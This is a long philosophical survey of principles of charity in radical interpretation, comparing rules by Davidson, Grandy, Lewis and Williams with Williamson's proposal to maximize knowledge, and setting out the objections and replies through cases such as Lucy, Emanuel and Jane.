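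His reply to McGinn works, within limits, because of the connection between a belief and its cause. Agreement comes afterwards, when the interpreter looks up and sees the same star. The reply therefore gives her no reason to look for further agreement, for example by crediting the stargazers with her own opinion of what stars are made of.

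## Charity that allows for explicable error

An explicable error is one that a sensible person in the same situation could easily make. People who take the stars for small lamps make this kind of error, because a star looks like a small light and nobody can judge its distance by looking up. If they have no telescopes, we should expect them to be wrong about what stars are made of, and if they were right, we would want to know how they had found out.

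Under some principles of charity, the interpreter must consider the subject's situation before crediting him with anything. Davidson allowed for this to some extent, and Richard Grandy, David Lewis and Robert Williams each made it central to a rule. Such a rule can stop the interpreter from crediting Paul with the belief that there is a philosopher in the garden. The belief would be true, but nothing in Paul's situation gives him a reason to hold it.

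### Davidson and Grandy: putting ourselves in someone's place

Davidson told interpreters to maximize agreement in a 1973 article that also mentions "intelligible error". According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Davidson's interpreter asks what she would believe in the speaker's position and assumes that he believes the same. She relies on this assumption most for sentences like "There goes a rabbit", which people accept or reject because of what is in front of them. With other sentences, the speaker has more ways to arrive reasonably at a belief the interpreter thinks is false, and she uses what she knows about his life to decide whether he has done so.

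Suppose a sailor says there is an island to the west, where the interpreter knows there is only water. If his chart shows an island there, she can conclude that he has a false belief. If he has no chart and is looking at empty sea on a clear day, she should consider whether he means something else by "island".

The interpreter starts with her own view of the world and what she knows about the speaker, and from these she works out what he believes and what his words mean. On this approach, Paul's remark is a false statement about the man in front of him, who prompted it.

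Davidson did not always give this allowance much weight. For example, he questioned whether the ancients believed the earth was flat. Siantonas notes that Aristotle argued against people who held this belief, naming Anaximenes, Anaxagoras and Democritus among them. It seems more charitable to Aristotle to accept that he had opponents who believed this.

In *Reference, meaning, and belief*, Grandy takes the purpose of translation to be predicting what people will do. We translate someone's words to work out what he believes and wants, then use that to predict his actions. We can't inspect his beliefs and desires directly, but we know how our own fit together, so we use ourselves as the model. If a translation connects someone's beliefs and desires in a way that is "too bizarre for us to make sense of", it is useless for prediction and we should look for another.

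Siantonas illustrates this with a bridegroom. On one translation, he wants to dance with his bride but thinks he will look clumsy. We know how much a wedding dance matters to people, so we predict he will dance anyway. On another translation, he wants to dance with an abacus and thinks this will halve Leeds United's shots on goal. We can't predict anything from this, because we don't even know whether he wants Leeds to win.

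Grandy's rule therefore starts from our own habits of thought, including the bad ones. If we would be unreasonable in someone's place, we should expect him to be unreasonable too. By this rule, Paul has misjudged the man he can see, as we might have done, and has no opinion about the other.

### Lewis: one method, different evidence

Lewis first considers a crude principle on which Karl simply shares our beliefs and desires, and then improves it. We should not credit Karl with a belief of ours that his life has given him no reason to share, and we should credit him with the errors we would have made with his evidence and training. To make this precise, Lewis says that there must be one inductive method *M*, which leads from evidence to beliefs, and one set of basic values *V*, which leads from beliefs to desires, such that:

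- *M* gives roughly our beliefs when we apply it to our evidence, and roughly Karl's beliefs when we apply it to his.
- *V* gives roughly our desires when we apply it to our beliefs, and roughly Karl's desires when we apply it to his.

Suppose that *M* includes expecting unfamiliar dogs to behave like the dogs one has met. Dogs have bitten us twice, but every dog in Karl's village is friendly. When a vicious stray comes up the road, *M* leads us to believe that it is dangerous and leads Karl to believe that it is harmless. Neither we nor Karl want to be bitten, so we want to cross the road, while Karl wants to stroke the dog. Karl's belief is false, but if we had followed the crude principle and attributed our own belief to him, we could not explain why he is holding out his hand.

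The word "roughly" matters because upbringing affects more than the evidence people have. For example, it may have made Karl wary of drawing conclusions from a few cases or given him a taste for raw eel. Common sense doesn't tell us exactly how upbringing changes someone's method and values, so Lewis ignores those changes and advises us not to apply the principle too strictly.

Read literally, the principle excludes almost nothing. Since Karl's evidence differs from ours, for any beliefs we attribute to him, some method yields those beliefs from his evidence and our beliefs from ours. One such method is to learn from experience unless you grew up in Karl's village, in which case you believe that umbrellas cause rain. Lewis has to restrict *M* to sensible methods, and he does appeal to "our notions of reason" when he says which beliefs Karl has been given no reason to share.

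In later work, according to Siantonas, Lewis wanted Karl's method itself to be rational. When a rational Karl sees a rabbit where he expected none, he gives up his assumption that he isn't in rabbit country rather than concluding that the rabbit fell out of a plane.

Lewis connects all this to Karl's behaviour through a second constraint, the Rationalization Principle. Of the things Karl could do at a given moment, the one he does should have the highest expected utility. We calculate this by weighting how much he would like each possible outcome by how likely he thinks it is. Lewis prefers to work out Karl's beliefs and desires first, treating his speech as just more behaviour to explain, and then interpret his language. At the party, Paul's evidence comes from only one of the two men, so he has a false belief about that man and no belief about the other.

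### Williams: the most reasonable interpretation

In *The Metaphysics of Representation* (2020), Robert Williams holds that the correct interpretation of a person is the one that makes her most reasonable, given what she has experienced and how she is disposed to act. To work out what she believes and desires, an interpreter therefore needs a theory of rationality as well as facts about her, but no longer needs to compare her with us.

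The woman who checks the BBC Sport website has experience of the site that supports the belief that it reports scores reliably, while everything she has seen of cause and effect counts against the belief that it makes anteaters belch. Similarly, Paul is more reasonable if he has misjudged a man he can see than if he has formed an opinion about a man he can't.

Williams assigns contents to particular states inside a person, and two imaginary characters show why. Smartypants thinks much as we do. Blockhead responds to every sensation exactly as Smartypants would, but only because a huge table in his head pairs each sensation with an action. When someone asks the time, both say, "It is 10am." Smartypants has seen a clock and wants to answer the question. Blockhead has no state that works like a belief or a desire, so he has no states to which an interpreter could assign such contents. An interpreter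 who looked only at experience and behaviour would have to treat the two alike.

### Describing the evidence first

These rules all start from the subject's situation, but it is hard to describe a situation as *evidence* without already saying something about the subject's mind. When we say that Paul can see a man with a martini, for example, we describe what his experience is of. If his evidence consists of experiences or beliefs with contents, the interpreter needs to know some of those contents before she can start working them out.

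Lewis avoids the circle by describing Karl's evidence in purely physical terms. But a pattern of light on the retina doesn't by itself support any belief. A botanist and a toddler standing in the same spot receive much the same light from a hedge, but only the botanist sees that it is hawthorn. The fact that a certain pattern of light has struck Karl's eyes is also a poor candidate for his evidence, because he probably has no opinions about his retinas. To apply *M*, we need a way to get from the light to what Karl learns from it.

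Colin McGinn illustrates the importance of this step with a brain that scientists keep alive in a vat and stimulate with electrodes. It says through a loudspeaker, "There is a round red thing before me." There is no round red thing before it, but it says this whenever an electrode sends a certain voltage to the back of the brain. If we interpret the sentence by what regularly prompts it, as McGinn thinks Davidson must, the brain is saying something true about an electrode.

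McGinn finds this incredible, because an ordinary person whose brain was in the same state would be talking about a red thing. McGinn would first use facts about the brain's perceptual system to work out what experiences the brain has, and then assume that the brain trusts them. On this interpretation, the brain has a false belief about a red thing, an error that anyone with those experiences would make.

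Williams also deals with perception first. He starts from the contents of perception and action, which he explains separately, and uses rationality to extend them to belief and desire. This removes the circle, but it makes his account of belief depend on a good account of perception.

An interpreter could instead try to work out everything at once. Lewis allows for this, since his imaginary interpreter has unlimited patience and can test every complete solution. But if she can choose the evidence along with the beliefs, she can make almost anyone reasonable. On the mad hypothesis, Kurt believes that it is dry whenever it rains. That belief would be reasonable if rain *looked* dry to him, and she could add that to the interpretation. So something has to limit what Kurt's experiences can be before we ask whether he responds to them sensibly. Timothy Williamson's view that a person's evidence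 is what she knows doesn't supply that limit by itself, because we can't say what Kurt knows without saying what he believes.

### Whose habits of thought?

Suppose a radiologist and her patient are looking at his X-ray, and she tries to work out what he believes by asking what she would believe in his position. If she keeps her medical training, she will conclude that he believes he has a hairline fracture, when in fact he sees only grey shapes. If she imagines away every difference between them, she will get the right answer, but only because she is imagining being him, which requires her to know already what he believes.

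A usable rule has to specify which of her own characteristics the interpreter should keep when she imagines herself in the other person's place. Lewis tells her to set aside her evidence and training but keep her method and basic values. This works well in the X-ray case because four years of radiology account for most of the difference between the two people.

Asking what you would think in someone else's place works less well when the two of you reason differently. Suppose that a roulette wheel has come up black ten times in a row, and a man bets heavily on red. Two interpreters use this method to work out what he believes. One thinks that red is now "due", so she takes him to think so too. The other knows that the earlier spins make no difference, so she decides that he has no view about the next spin and simply likes betting on red.

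Grandy can reply that we should keep whichever interpretation predicts better. If the man switches to black after a run of reds, the first interpreter was right. The second could have reached the same conclusion by remembering that many gamblers reason this way, even though she doesn't. This is good advice for an interpreter, but it has her rely on facts about how people in general think instead of on her own habits. On the constitutive reading, a defender of the principle of humanity would also have to specify whose habits determine what the gambler believes, and "ours" doesn't specify this when our habits differ.

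Lewis leaves a similar question open. He tells us to credit Karl with the errors we "would have made, or should have made" with his evidence. These can differ, since the first interpreter would have believed that red was due but shouldn't have.

Williams uses only the second standard, what someone in that situation ought to believe, so the interpreter's own bad habits don't affect the interpretation. He can still attribute fallacies to people, because his rule is to choose the most reasonable interpretation that fits all of a person's dispositions, and sometimes every interpretation that fits makes the person somewhat unreasonable. If the gambler always bets against the last run of colours and tells his friends that the wheel has to even out, the least strange explanation may be that he believes the fallacy.

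### Lucy and the void

If reasonableness is to replace our own habits of thought, we need to know what it requires. The least controversial requirements are that a person have consistent beliefs, revise them properly as evidence comes in, and do what she believes will get her what she wants. Williams calls this structural rationality because it concerns how attitudes fit together, whatever they are about.

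He argues that it is too weak. In *The Nature of Representation* (2015), an Imperfect Cognitions interview, he describes a "wild and crazy" kind of interpretation on which a person believes that the universe is empty except for the small region she can perceive and affect. Williams calls this difficulty the bubble puzzle in *Representational scepticism* (2016).

Siantonas explains it with a woman named Lucy. She lives in Leeds, several centuries ago, so she has no way of seeing or affecting what is happening in York at this moment. She recently went to York to look at a house she wants to buy, and she expects to sleep there next Tuesday. Compare two interpretations of her present state of mind:

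- **Standard:** Lucy believes that the house is standing in York now, and she wants to own it.
- **Paranoid:** Lucy believes that there is nothing at all beyond her surroundings, and she doesn't mind.

On Paranoid, Lucy believes that there was a house in front of her when she was in York and that there will be one in front of her on Tuesday, but that there is nothing there in between. Her beliefs are consistent, and she revises them whenever she sees something new. Paranoid also makes sense of her actions. If she signs a contract, on Standard she does so because she wants to own the house, while on Paranoid she does so because she wants to sleep in a pleasant bedroom on Tuesday and thinks that signing will bring this about.

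Paranoid is obviously wrong, but structural rationality doesn't rule it out. Williams concludes that interpretation depends on *substantive* rationality, which also concerns what it is reasonable to believe and want. Lucy has good reason to think that houses go on existing when she leaves. If she believed in the void, she would be ignoring that reason, even if the belief fitted perfectly with her others.

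This commits Williams to a fairly demanding view of evidence. On a third interpretation, Lucy has no opinion about whether the house currently exists. That interpretation is also wrong, so Williams has to say that suspending judgment would be less reasonable than believing in the house, not just that she *may* believe in it. Siantonas, following Williams, calls a theory of knowledge of this kind "intolerantly anti-sceptical". Someone who thinks that a cautious person could reasonably withhold judgment about everything out of sight can't use Williams's solution.

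Williams outlines a theory of interpretation and leaves it to others to give a full account of what is reasonable, which he thinks we need anyway. In *Normative Reference Magnets*, he extends this approach to morality. To explain why people with very different moral opinions can still share the concept of wrongness, he combines the approach with assumptions about what we ought to do. His rule therefore gives definite results only once we have taken a position on what people ought to believe and do.

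Truth maximization would reject Paranoid more simply, since York does exist. But suppose lightning burnt the house down an hour ago and no news has reached Leeds. Lucy still believes it is standing. That belief now lowers her proportion of true beliefs and adds nothing to their number. On Williams's rule, though, attributing it to her counts in favour of an interpretation as much as it did before the fire, because her evidence hasn't changed.

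### Reasonable beliefs about the wrong thing

Rationality may still depend too much on what is going on inside someone's head to determine what her beliefs are about. Siantonas tests Williams's rule with four cases, two of them based on objections from Williamson.

Sarah sees someone with red hair and remembers an old acquaintance. "He had red hair just like that," she thinks. "Always talking about his squash team." Robbie is the only person she has met who fits this description. She has good reason to trust her memory, but this seems equally true whether "he" refers to Robbie or to Bob, a stranger in the café over the road.

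In the second case, another brain has been in a vat for several decades. It has an experience of a tall woman standing in front of it and thinks, "She's tall." By coincidence, a tall woman called Sally is standing in front of the vat. Believing that things are as they appear is usually reasonable, so Williams's rule seems to imply that the brain is thinking about Sally, though she has had no effect on it.

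Siantonas answers both objections by making rationality depend partly on where a belief comes from. A memory of red hair normally comes from having seen red hair. If Sarah's thought is about Bob, her memory has malfunctioned, and the belief is less reasonable than it feels. Williams favours a similar account, taken from Alvin Plantinga, on which beliefs should come from properly working faculties. The brain may be somewhat reasonable in believing that *a* tall woman is in front of it, but none of its faculties is responding to Sally, so it has no comparable reason to believe anything about her in particular.

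In the third case, Hardy, who has never taken any interest in prime numbers, mutters, "There are that many of them." There are 21 primes between 100 and 200, which follows from basic principles of arithmetic that Hardy accepts. Should we therefore prefer to interpret him as saying that there are 21? He has conclusive reasons to believe it, but he couldn't work it out from them.

Siantonas distinguishes having good reasons for a belief from holding it *for* those reasons. A crooked accountant who believes that the figures add up because it suits him is irrational even if they do add up. Hardy's belief would be no better than a lucky guess, so it would not count in his favor if we maximize rationality of the second kind.

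In the last case, Suzy goes to a party at John's house and sees a red bean bag and a blue one. John, who is usually honest, falsely tells her that a trick light is making the red bag look red and that the one that looks blue is really red. She listens politely and forgets about it. The next day she remembers "that one, which was red and in the middle". After what John told her, she ought to believe that the *blue* bag is red, so maximizing rationality seems to imply that she is talking about the blue bag, when she is plainly talking about the red one.

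Siantonas replies that Suzy's belief comes from seeing the bag, not from what John said. She was unreasonable to ignore him, but she did so on either interpretation, so this can't help us choose between them. The interpretations differ over whether seeing a red bag led her to believe that a red bag was red or that a blue bag was, and the first is clearly more reasonable.

This reply works only if the source of Suzy's belief is settled before we decide what the belief is about. Williams can meet this condition, because he interprets states inside her, and we can trace how a state came about without knowing its content. Siantonas presents these replies as options and leaves it to supporters of the view to say exactly how they will build causes into rationality.

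Williams's rule can't set too strict a standard for reasonable belief. Paul's eyes were working, but he was wrong about the man with the martini, and the rule gives the right answer about him only if his mistake can still be reasonable. If a belief were reasonable only when everything between the world and the believer had gone right, Paul's belief would not be reasonable. The rule would then favour interpretations that removed his mistake, just as truth maximization did.

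## Williamson's proposal to maximize knowledge

Timothy Williamson proposes that the correct interpretation of a person is the one on which she knows the most, counting the judgements she keeps to herself as well as those she voices. Making her beliefs reasonable does not count in an interpretation's favour. Paul's belief that the man with the martini is a philosopher is false, so it does not count as knowledge, however reasonable it is. But Paul can see where the man is standing and what he is holding, and he knows these things if he is thinking about that man.

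According to McGlynn's *Interpretation and Knowledge Maximization* (2012), Williamson intends the constitutive reading, as Lewis did, but doesn't share Lewis's aim of deriving the mental facts from the physical ones. His rule would be an odd starting point for that project, because applying it means counting states of knowledge, and he thinks knowledge is a mental state that nobody can analyse into simpler parts.

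He also identifies a person's evidence with what she knows, so two complete interpretations of her can differ over what evidence she has.

### From assertion to scepticism

Williamson first proposed the rule in a footnote to "Knowing and Asserting" (1996), where he argues that we should assert only what we know. Suppose you hold one of the million tickets in a lottery, and the draw has taken place but nobody has announced the result. A friend who knows only the odds tells you, "Your ticket didn't win." She is almost certainly right, but she shouldn't have said it, because she didn't know it.

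Lewis had explained what it is for a community to speak a particular language in terms of a convention of truthfulness, under which people try to say only what is true in that language. Williamson tentatively suggested replacing this with a convention of saying only what one knows. In both the footnote and his book *Knowledge and Its Limits* (2000), he presented replacing truth with knowledge in the principle of charity as a consequence of this suggestion.

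McGlynn notes that Williamson never spelled out the argument. Presumably, it is that if speakers try to say only what they know, an interpreter should prefer interpretations on which they succeed. That would support a rule about assertions, but Williamson's rule also covers silent judgements, and people have no convention about what to think when they say nothing.

Williamson leaves the convention out of his later presentations of the rule, a 2004 article and a chapter of *The Philosophy of Philosophy* (2007). There he uses the rule mainly to answer a certain kind of sceptic.

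### The sceptic about mountains

Williamson's "judgement sceptic" asks whether we apply our concepts correctly, whereas a more familiar sceptic asks how we know that we aren't dreaming. A judgement sceptic may grant that we see a great mass of rock rising from the plain in northern Italy but doubt that we are right to judge it a mountain. Terry Horgan, for example, argues that vagueness is a form of incoherence and that the world can't be incoherent, so there are no vague objects and, strictly speaking, no mountains. Another judgement sceptic, by Williamson's account, is Paul Churchland, who denies that people have beliefs and desires. Williamson thinks such sceptics can raise similar doubts about our concepts of knowledge and possibility.

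He first replies that he knows there are mountains in northern Italy, so this is part of his evidence. A theory on which there are no mountains there conflicts with that evidence. Siantonas adds that glaciologists rely on the same evidence to explain how ice shaped the region, and mountaineers to plan expeditions.

The sceptic will want Williamson to retreat to less contentious evidence, such as the fact that he is *inclined to judge* that there are mountains. In *Philosophical "Intuitions" and Scepticism about Judgement* (2004), he refuses, arguing that the pressure to retreat comes from an impossible ideal on which we could always identify our evidence without difficulty. We can be wrong about our own inclinations too, so retreating to them wouldn't satisfy that ideal.

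Siantonas sets out a better argument for the sceptic. Not every culture divides up the landscape as we do. Some people might look at northern Italy and say that the earth's crust is sharply folded there but that there are no mountains. If we say "mountain" only because of where we grew up, we seem lucky to have ended up judging correctly. Since people much like us, judging in much the same way, get it wrong, our belief looks unsafe, and an unsafe belief is neither knowledge nor, on Williamson's view, evidence. Because other cultures exist, Williamson can't dismiss this argument as far-fetched, as he can the possibility that he is a brain in a vat.

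Williamson could insist that we are right and they are wrong, but he thinks that without a further reason this would look like "special pleading on our own behalf". He therefore looks for a reason to expect beliefs to be true whoever holds them.

### Why evolution is not enough

Evolution seems to provide one. A thirsty traveller who correctly believes that there is an oasis to the north will walk there and drink, while a traveller who is wrong about where the water is may die. We might therefore expect natural selection to favour creatures with true beliefs.

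Siantonas shows what is wrong with this argument by giving the traveller a stranger set of beliefs. The traveller believes that *Question Time*, a British television debate, is being filmed to the north, and he wants to be in the audience. He also believes that audience members drink to show they are ready to ask a question. So he walks north, reaches the oasis and drinks.

We can construct such an interpretation for anyone. Pair each proposition P with another proposition P′. Here the proposition that the traveller is in the audience has as its partner the proposition that he is at the oasis, and the pairing leaves walking north unchanged. Call P *true\** if P′ is true, and *good\** for someone if P′ is good for him. The explanation of his journey then goes as follows:

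1. He believes that if he walks north, he will be in the audience. This is false, but it is true\*, because if he walks north he will be at the oasis.
2. He wants to be in the audience. This is good\* for him, because being at the oasis is good for him.
3. He acts on this belief and desire, and so brings about something that is actually good for him.

A creature with true\* beliefs and good\* desires therefore does just as well as one with true beliefs and good desires. Selection depends on what creatures do, and the two do the same things. Evolution can explain why our ancestors found water, but we can conclude that they had true beliefs about water only if we already assume that their beliefs were about water rather than television. This is why Williamson says that evolutionary explanations presuppose what they should explain.

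Nobody thinks that our ancestors had beliefs about *Question Time*. One explanation is that the programme didn't exist yet, so it had no causal effect on them. Another is that they would have been wrong about almost everything to do with it, and nobody can think about a thing while being that wrong about it. Williamson thinks both explanations are partly right, but he constructs a case in which they lead to different conclusions.

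### Emanuel, Celia and Elsie

Emanuel is confident that he can tell people's character and past from their faces. He looks at Celia, a stranger standing a few feet away, and makes a series of judgements about her life. Williamson doesn't say how many, so suppose there are ten, such as that she is a widow, that she trained as a vet and that she can't swim. Emanuel also judges, "She is standing in front of me." None of the ten biographical judgements is true of Celia, but by chance they are all true of Elsie, whom Emanuel has never met or heard of.

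| Whom "she" refers to | True beliefs (T) | False beliefs | Knowledge (K) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Celia | 1 | 10 | 1 |
| Elsie | 10 | 1 | 0 |

T favours Elsie by ten to one. Williamson calls this result "a descriptive theory of reference gone mad". On such a theory, we refer to whatever best fits our descriptions, and Emanuel's descriptions fit Elsie, a woman he has no beliefs about.

K favours Celia by one to nothing. Emanuel knows that Celia is standing in front of him because he can see that she is. If "she" refers to Elsie, his ten biographical judgements are true, but only by luck, like the belief of the man at the weather screen. He formed them by looking at Celia's face and would have formed them whatever Elsie's life had been like. If he made a hundred such judgements, T would favour Elsie by a hundred to one, but K would still favour Celia by one to nothing. If he also noticed that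 Celia had dark hair, K would favour her by two to nothing.

Jackman's weights also favour Celia, but only if Emanuel trusts his eyes more than his gift. Williamson's rule doesn't depend on this. Even if Emanuel trusted his gift more, he would presumably still know something about the woman in front of him, and he would still know nothing about Elsie.

This case concerns one use of one pronoun, but Williamson applies his rule to a person's whole system of thoughts. McGlynn reports the objection that an interpreter should first look for the general rule Emanuel follows when he uses "she". If the rule is that "she" refers to the woman he is attending to, then it refers to Celia here, and an interpreter who maximized truth over all of Emanuel's other uses of the word might have discovered that rule.

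Williamson suggests that a single case can still show which interpretation a principle favours when nothing else outweighs it. This is a fair defence, but although truth maximization favours the wrong woman in this case, it might not favour her once we took into account everything else Emanuel thinks.

### Channels for knowledge

The natural explanation is that Emanuel is thinking about Celia because she is causing his judgements and Elsie isn't. Williamson agrees that causation matters but thinks this explanation is incomplete, because many things cause a judgement without being what it is about. In a variation Siantonas suggests, Elsie is a nurse who assisted at the plastic surgery that gave Celia her present face. Elsie is then one of the causes of Emanuel's judgements, since he is responding to features she helped to shape, but he still isn't thinking about her.

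A causal theorist who says only that reference requires the right kind of connection still has to say which kind that is. Williamson's answer is, roughly, that a causal connection to a thing lets us refer to it if and only if the connection is a channel for knowledge about it. By looking at Celia, Emanuel can learn the colour of her hair. He can't learn anything about Elsie this way, even if she was at the operation, because he doesn't know that there was an operation or that a nurse was there.

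Siantonas gives another example, a computer login screen that shows an Alpine valley. The picture naturally leads him to think about the valley, but not about the glaciers that carved it or the liquid crystals that display it, although all of them help cause his experience. On Williamson's account, this is because the picture gives him knowledge of the valley but not of the glaciers or the crystals. The account also allows for differences between viewers. A glaciologist might be able to tell from the valley's shape how the ice once moved, and it would be natural for her to think about the glacier.

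Davidson needed a second person to explain why the stargazer's "There's one" is about a star and not about the light reaching her eyes. Williamson can explain this without a second person, because when the stargazer looks up, she learns where the star is but nothing about what is happening on her retinas.

A purely causal theory also has trouble with things that have no effects on us. We can think about the number seven, although it doesn't cause anything. Williamson hopes his rule can cover such cases because we know things about numbers. Siantonas gives the example of the next child born into the British line of succession, whom he calls Princeling. An unborn child can't have caused his thoughts, but he knows that Princeling will come ahead of anyone in the previous generation who is already behind Princeling's royal parent. This knowledge helps explain how he can refer to the child.

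Williamson also considers a version of the original case in which Emanuel *does* know Elsie. From long acquaintance, he knows all ten facts about her, including that she is a widow and that she trained as a vet. He looks at Celia and makes the same ten judgements from her face, without being reminded of Elsie. If "she" refers to Elsie, all ten seem to be things he knows, so K appears to favour Elsie by ten to one, even though he is surely still thinking about Celia.

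Williamson replies that what Emanuel knows about Elsie plays no part in causing these judgements. Emanuel makes them because of how Celia looks, so they don't express his knowledge of Elsie, even if their contents match it. When we calculate K, we therefore have to count particular states of mind and ask how each one arose. Emanuel's long-standing beliefs about Elsie are knowledge whichever woman "she" refers to, so they make no difference to the comparison. His ten new judgements are not knowledge on either interpretation, so K still favours Celia by one to nothing.

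The reply depends on his not confusing the two women. If he had mistaken Celia for Elsie, he would have been drawing on what he knew about Elsie, and Williamson could not have given this reply.

### How the rule leaves room for error

On the interpretation that Williamson's rule selects, Emanuel knows one thing about Celia and is wrong about ten. The rule allows this because it counts knowledge in an interpretation's favor but doesn't count error or ignorance against it. To explain how people could be massively mistaken if interpretation maximizes their knowledge, Williamson says that error usually involves ignorance and that we should expect people to be ignorant of a great deal.

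Siantonas finds this answer unhelpful. There are four ways a person can stand to a truth:

- She knows it.
- She believes it without knowing it.
- She believes that it is false.
- She has no opinion about it.

The first adds one to K and the others add nothing. Widespread ignorance could therefore consist entirely of having no opinion, and K alone gives an interpreter no reason to attribute any false beliefs. An interpretation on which Emanuel has no views about Celia's past would score one, the same as the interpretation on which he has ten false views about it.

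Siantonas solves the problem by looking at how beliefs are built. He starts with a speaker, Tom, who accepts three sentences containing words we don't know, to this effect:

1. Every bloof is a vern.
2. Every vern is a miggle.
3. There are bloofs that aren't miggles.

The first two sentences imply that all bloofs are miggles, which contradicts the third. Whatever the new words mean, at least one of the sentences is false, so Tom knows at most two of these things. He might know the first two if bloofs are robins, verns are birds and miggles are animals, but then he is wrong that some robins are not animals. Or he might know the last two if bloofs are animals, verns are robins and miggles are birds, but then he is wrong that all animals are robins.

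An interpreter could raise Tom's score to three only by letting words change meaning between sentences. For instance, "bloof" could mean *robin* in the first sentence and *animal* in the third. But then Tom's words would have no settled meanings, and the interpreter could pair each sentence with anything he knew. If each word must mean the same thing in every sentence, maximizing Tom's knowledge will still leave him with a false belief.

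Siantonas argues that thoughts are built from recurring concepts, just as sentences are built from recurring words. Emanuel has eleven states of belief that he would express with "she", and a complete interpretation has to give each of them a content. An interpreter can't leave out the ones that would be false, and she can't let "she" refer to Celia when he thinks about where she is standing but to Elsie when he thinks about her past. She also can't freely change what he means by "widow". If she took it to mean *married woman*, he might be right about Celia, but he would be wrong about his widowed aunt, whom he has known all his life.

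People can also be consistent and wrong. Suppose the ancients said that the earth was flat and that it went on beyond the furthest hills, and they knew the second claim was true. If their word for the earth meant only the land they had explored, they might have known that "the earth is flat" was roughly true, but their second claim would be false. An interpreter who takes the word to mean the whole earth preserves their knowledge that it went on beyond the hills and leaves them with a false belief about its shape.

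She also gains nothing by deciding that their word for "flat" meant *round*. The sentence would then be true, so T would go up by one, but K would stay the same because people who had not made the necessary observations would not know it.

### Natural contents

An interpreter can sometimes improve someone's score even when the concepts involved recur in his other beliefs. Suppose an interpreter takes Emanuel's word "widow" to mean *woman who has lost her husband, or who is Celia*. His beliefs about his aunt and every other widow he knows are unaffected, but "She is a widow" is now true of Celia. It is also hard to see how he could have been wrong, since anyone who is Celia automatically qualifies. If we count this as knowledge and do the same for his other nine biographical judgements, K for Celia rises from one to eleven and all his mistakes disappear.

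Williamson can reject this interpretation by appealing to what Lewis called naturalness. Some properties mark real similarities between things, while others group things arbitrarily. Women whose husbands have died have something in common, but adding Celia to the group makes it arbitrary. Other things being equal, an interpretation is better if it gives people's words and concepts more natural contents.

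According to McGlynn, Williamson has the Stone Age believers in quantum mechanics in mind when he introduces naturalness to keep the anti-sceptical effect of his rule within reasonable limits. Williamson doesn't say how much knowledge an interpreter should give up for a more natural set of contents. The answer is clear enough for "widow or Celia", but it might not be for a word people use for two superficially similar minerals, if one interpretation gives them more knowledge and the other picks out a single chemical kind.

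### What the rule offers against the sceptic

People point at Mont Blanc and the Matterhorn and call them mountains. They say that it is cold at the top and that the way up is steep. Under K, the better interpretation of "mountain" is a large, steep rise in the land, because on that interpretation people know many such things. If the word meant something so demanding that nothing could be a mountain, they would know none of them.

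Maximizing knowledge also lets us be generous to the people who talk about folds in the crust. They know plenty about the same landscape, although they describe it differently, so they are no longer evidence that people like us easily go wrong. Williamson concludes that beliefs by their nature tend to be knowledge, and therefore tend to be true. On his view, our ancestors had some primitive knowledge as soon as they had primitive beliefs. But he makes clear in the 2004 article that this doesn't explain *how* we know in any particular case.

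McGlynn doubts that such a general argument can answer the philosophers Williamson has in mind. Horgan argues directly that vague objects are impossible. He doesn't rely on other cultures judging differently, or on our evidence failing to rule out a world without mountains. Churchland likewise argues directly that everyday psychology is a failed theory, because it explains too little and fits badly with the rest of science. These arguments may be wrong, but showing that beliefs tend to be true doesn't show where the arguments go wrong. Churchland is also an awkward example of a judgement sceptic, because he denies that there are any beliefs, true or false.

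The rule also doesn't guarantee as much as Williamson's conclusion suggests. An interpretation can give someone the *most* knowledge available without making *most* of her beliefs knowledge, just as Wilson's rule could leave most of a speaker's beliefs about Aristotle false. If Horgan were right, people couldn't know on any interpretation that Mont Blanc is a vague object of the kind he rejects. On the best interpretation, their words might express some other knowledge, or they might know very little.

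McGlynn adds that we shouldn't want too strong a guarantee. Past communities could surely have had mostly false beliefs about morality, religion or science, and he would count it against Williamson's rule if the rule made this impossible. The rule can allow for such communities if it requires only the most knowledge available. But a judgement sceptic can then ask how we know that our own beliefs about mountains are any better than theirs about the gods, and Williamson would have to answer by defending our beliefs about mountains directly.

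## Objections to knowledge maximization and the repairs offered

McGlynn objects to the rule itself as well as to its use against sceptics. He accepts that an interpreter who ignores causal connections will go wrong about Emanuel, but he does not accept that these connections matter because they give us knowledge. In his view, people can refer to things they know nothing about.

### Reference without knowledge

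Suppose Emanuel is looking at Celia's reflection in a mirror and doesn't realize it. He makes the same mistaken judgements about her life and adds, "She is standing in front of me." This is now false too, since Celia is standing somewhere else. If "she" refers to Celia, he knows none of what he judges. If it refers to Elsie, his judgements about her life are true by luck, so he doesn't know those either. K is zero for both women, but Emanuel is surely still thinking about Celia.

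McGlynn admits that this example depends on an artificial restriction. Anyone looking at a face in a mirror would normally notice something about it, such as the colour of the person's hair, and a single judgement of that kind would put Celia ahead by one piece of knowledge to none. He therefore constructs a case that doesn't limit what the subject can notice.

Jane is taking part in a trial of a powerful hallucinogenic drug. She seems to see several people in her cubicle, but only one of them, Helen, is real. Helen looks no more solid to her than the others. Jane keeps her attention on Helen and thinks, "She is beautiful. She is freckled. She has green eyes." She is right each time, and she is clearly thinking about Helen.

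McGlynn gives two reasons for denying that Jane *knows* any of this. She knows the drug will make her hallucinate, so she has good reason to distrust her eyes. Her beliefs are also unsafe, because she could easily have focused on one of the hallucinated figures and formed similar beliefs that were not true.

Safety here has to cover beliefs *similar* to the one in question. Helen has freckles in every situation that could easily have arisen, so Jane's belief that Helen is freckled could hardly have been false. But this isn't enough for knowledge. Someone who guesses that 78 and 96 make 174 has a belief that couldn't possibly have been false, yet she doesn't know the answer, since she could just as easily have guessed 173. Williamson has adopted almost the same version of safety, so he can't easily object that McGlynn's standard is too high.

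Some philosophers would say that if Jane had attended to a hallucinated figure, "She is freckled" would have been neither true nor false, because "she" would have referred to nobody. McGlynn thinks that even if they are right, Jane's belief about Helen is unsafe. A belief is safe only if the believer could not easily have failed to get things right, and someone whose thought has no truth value has failed to get things right.

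He compares Jane to the driver in a well-known example, who passes through a district full of barn façades and happens to look at the only real barn. Many philosophers deny that the driver knows he is looking at a barn, although he sees it clearly. But they don't doubt that he is thinking about the building in front of him.

The case also threatens Williamson's account of causal connections, on which a connection to a thing lets us refer to that thing if and only if the connection is a channel for knowledge about it. Jane's connection to Helen lets her think about Helen without giving her any knowledge about Helen. McGlynn can still accept the other half of the account, that any channel for knowledge about a thing lets us refer to it.

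### Ties and possible knowledge

Siantonas thinks that McGlynn overstates the problem. No interpretation of "she" gives Jane any knowledge, so the rule selects no one rather than the wrong person.

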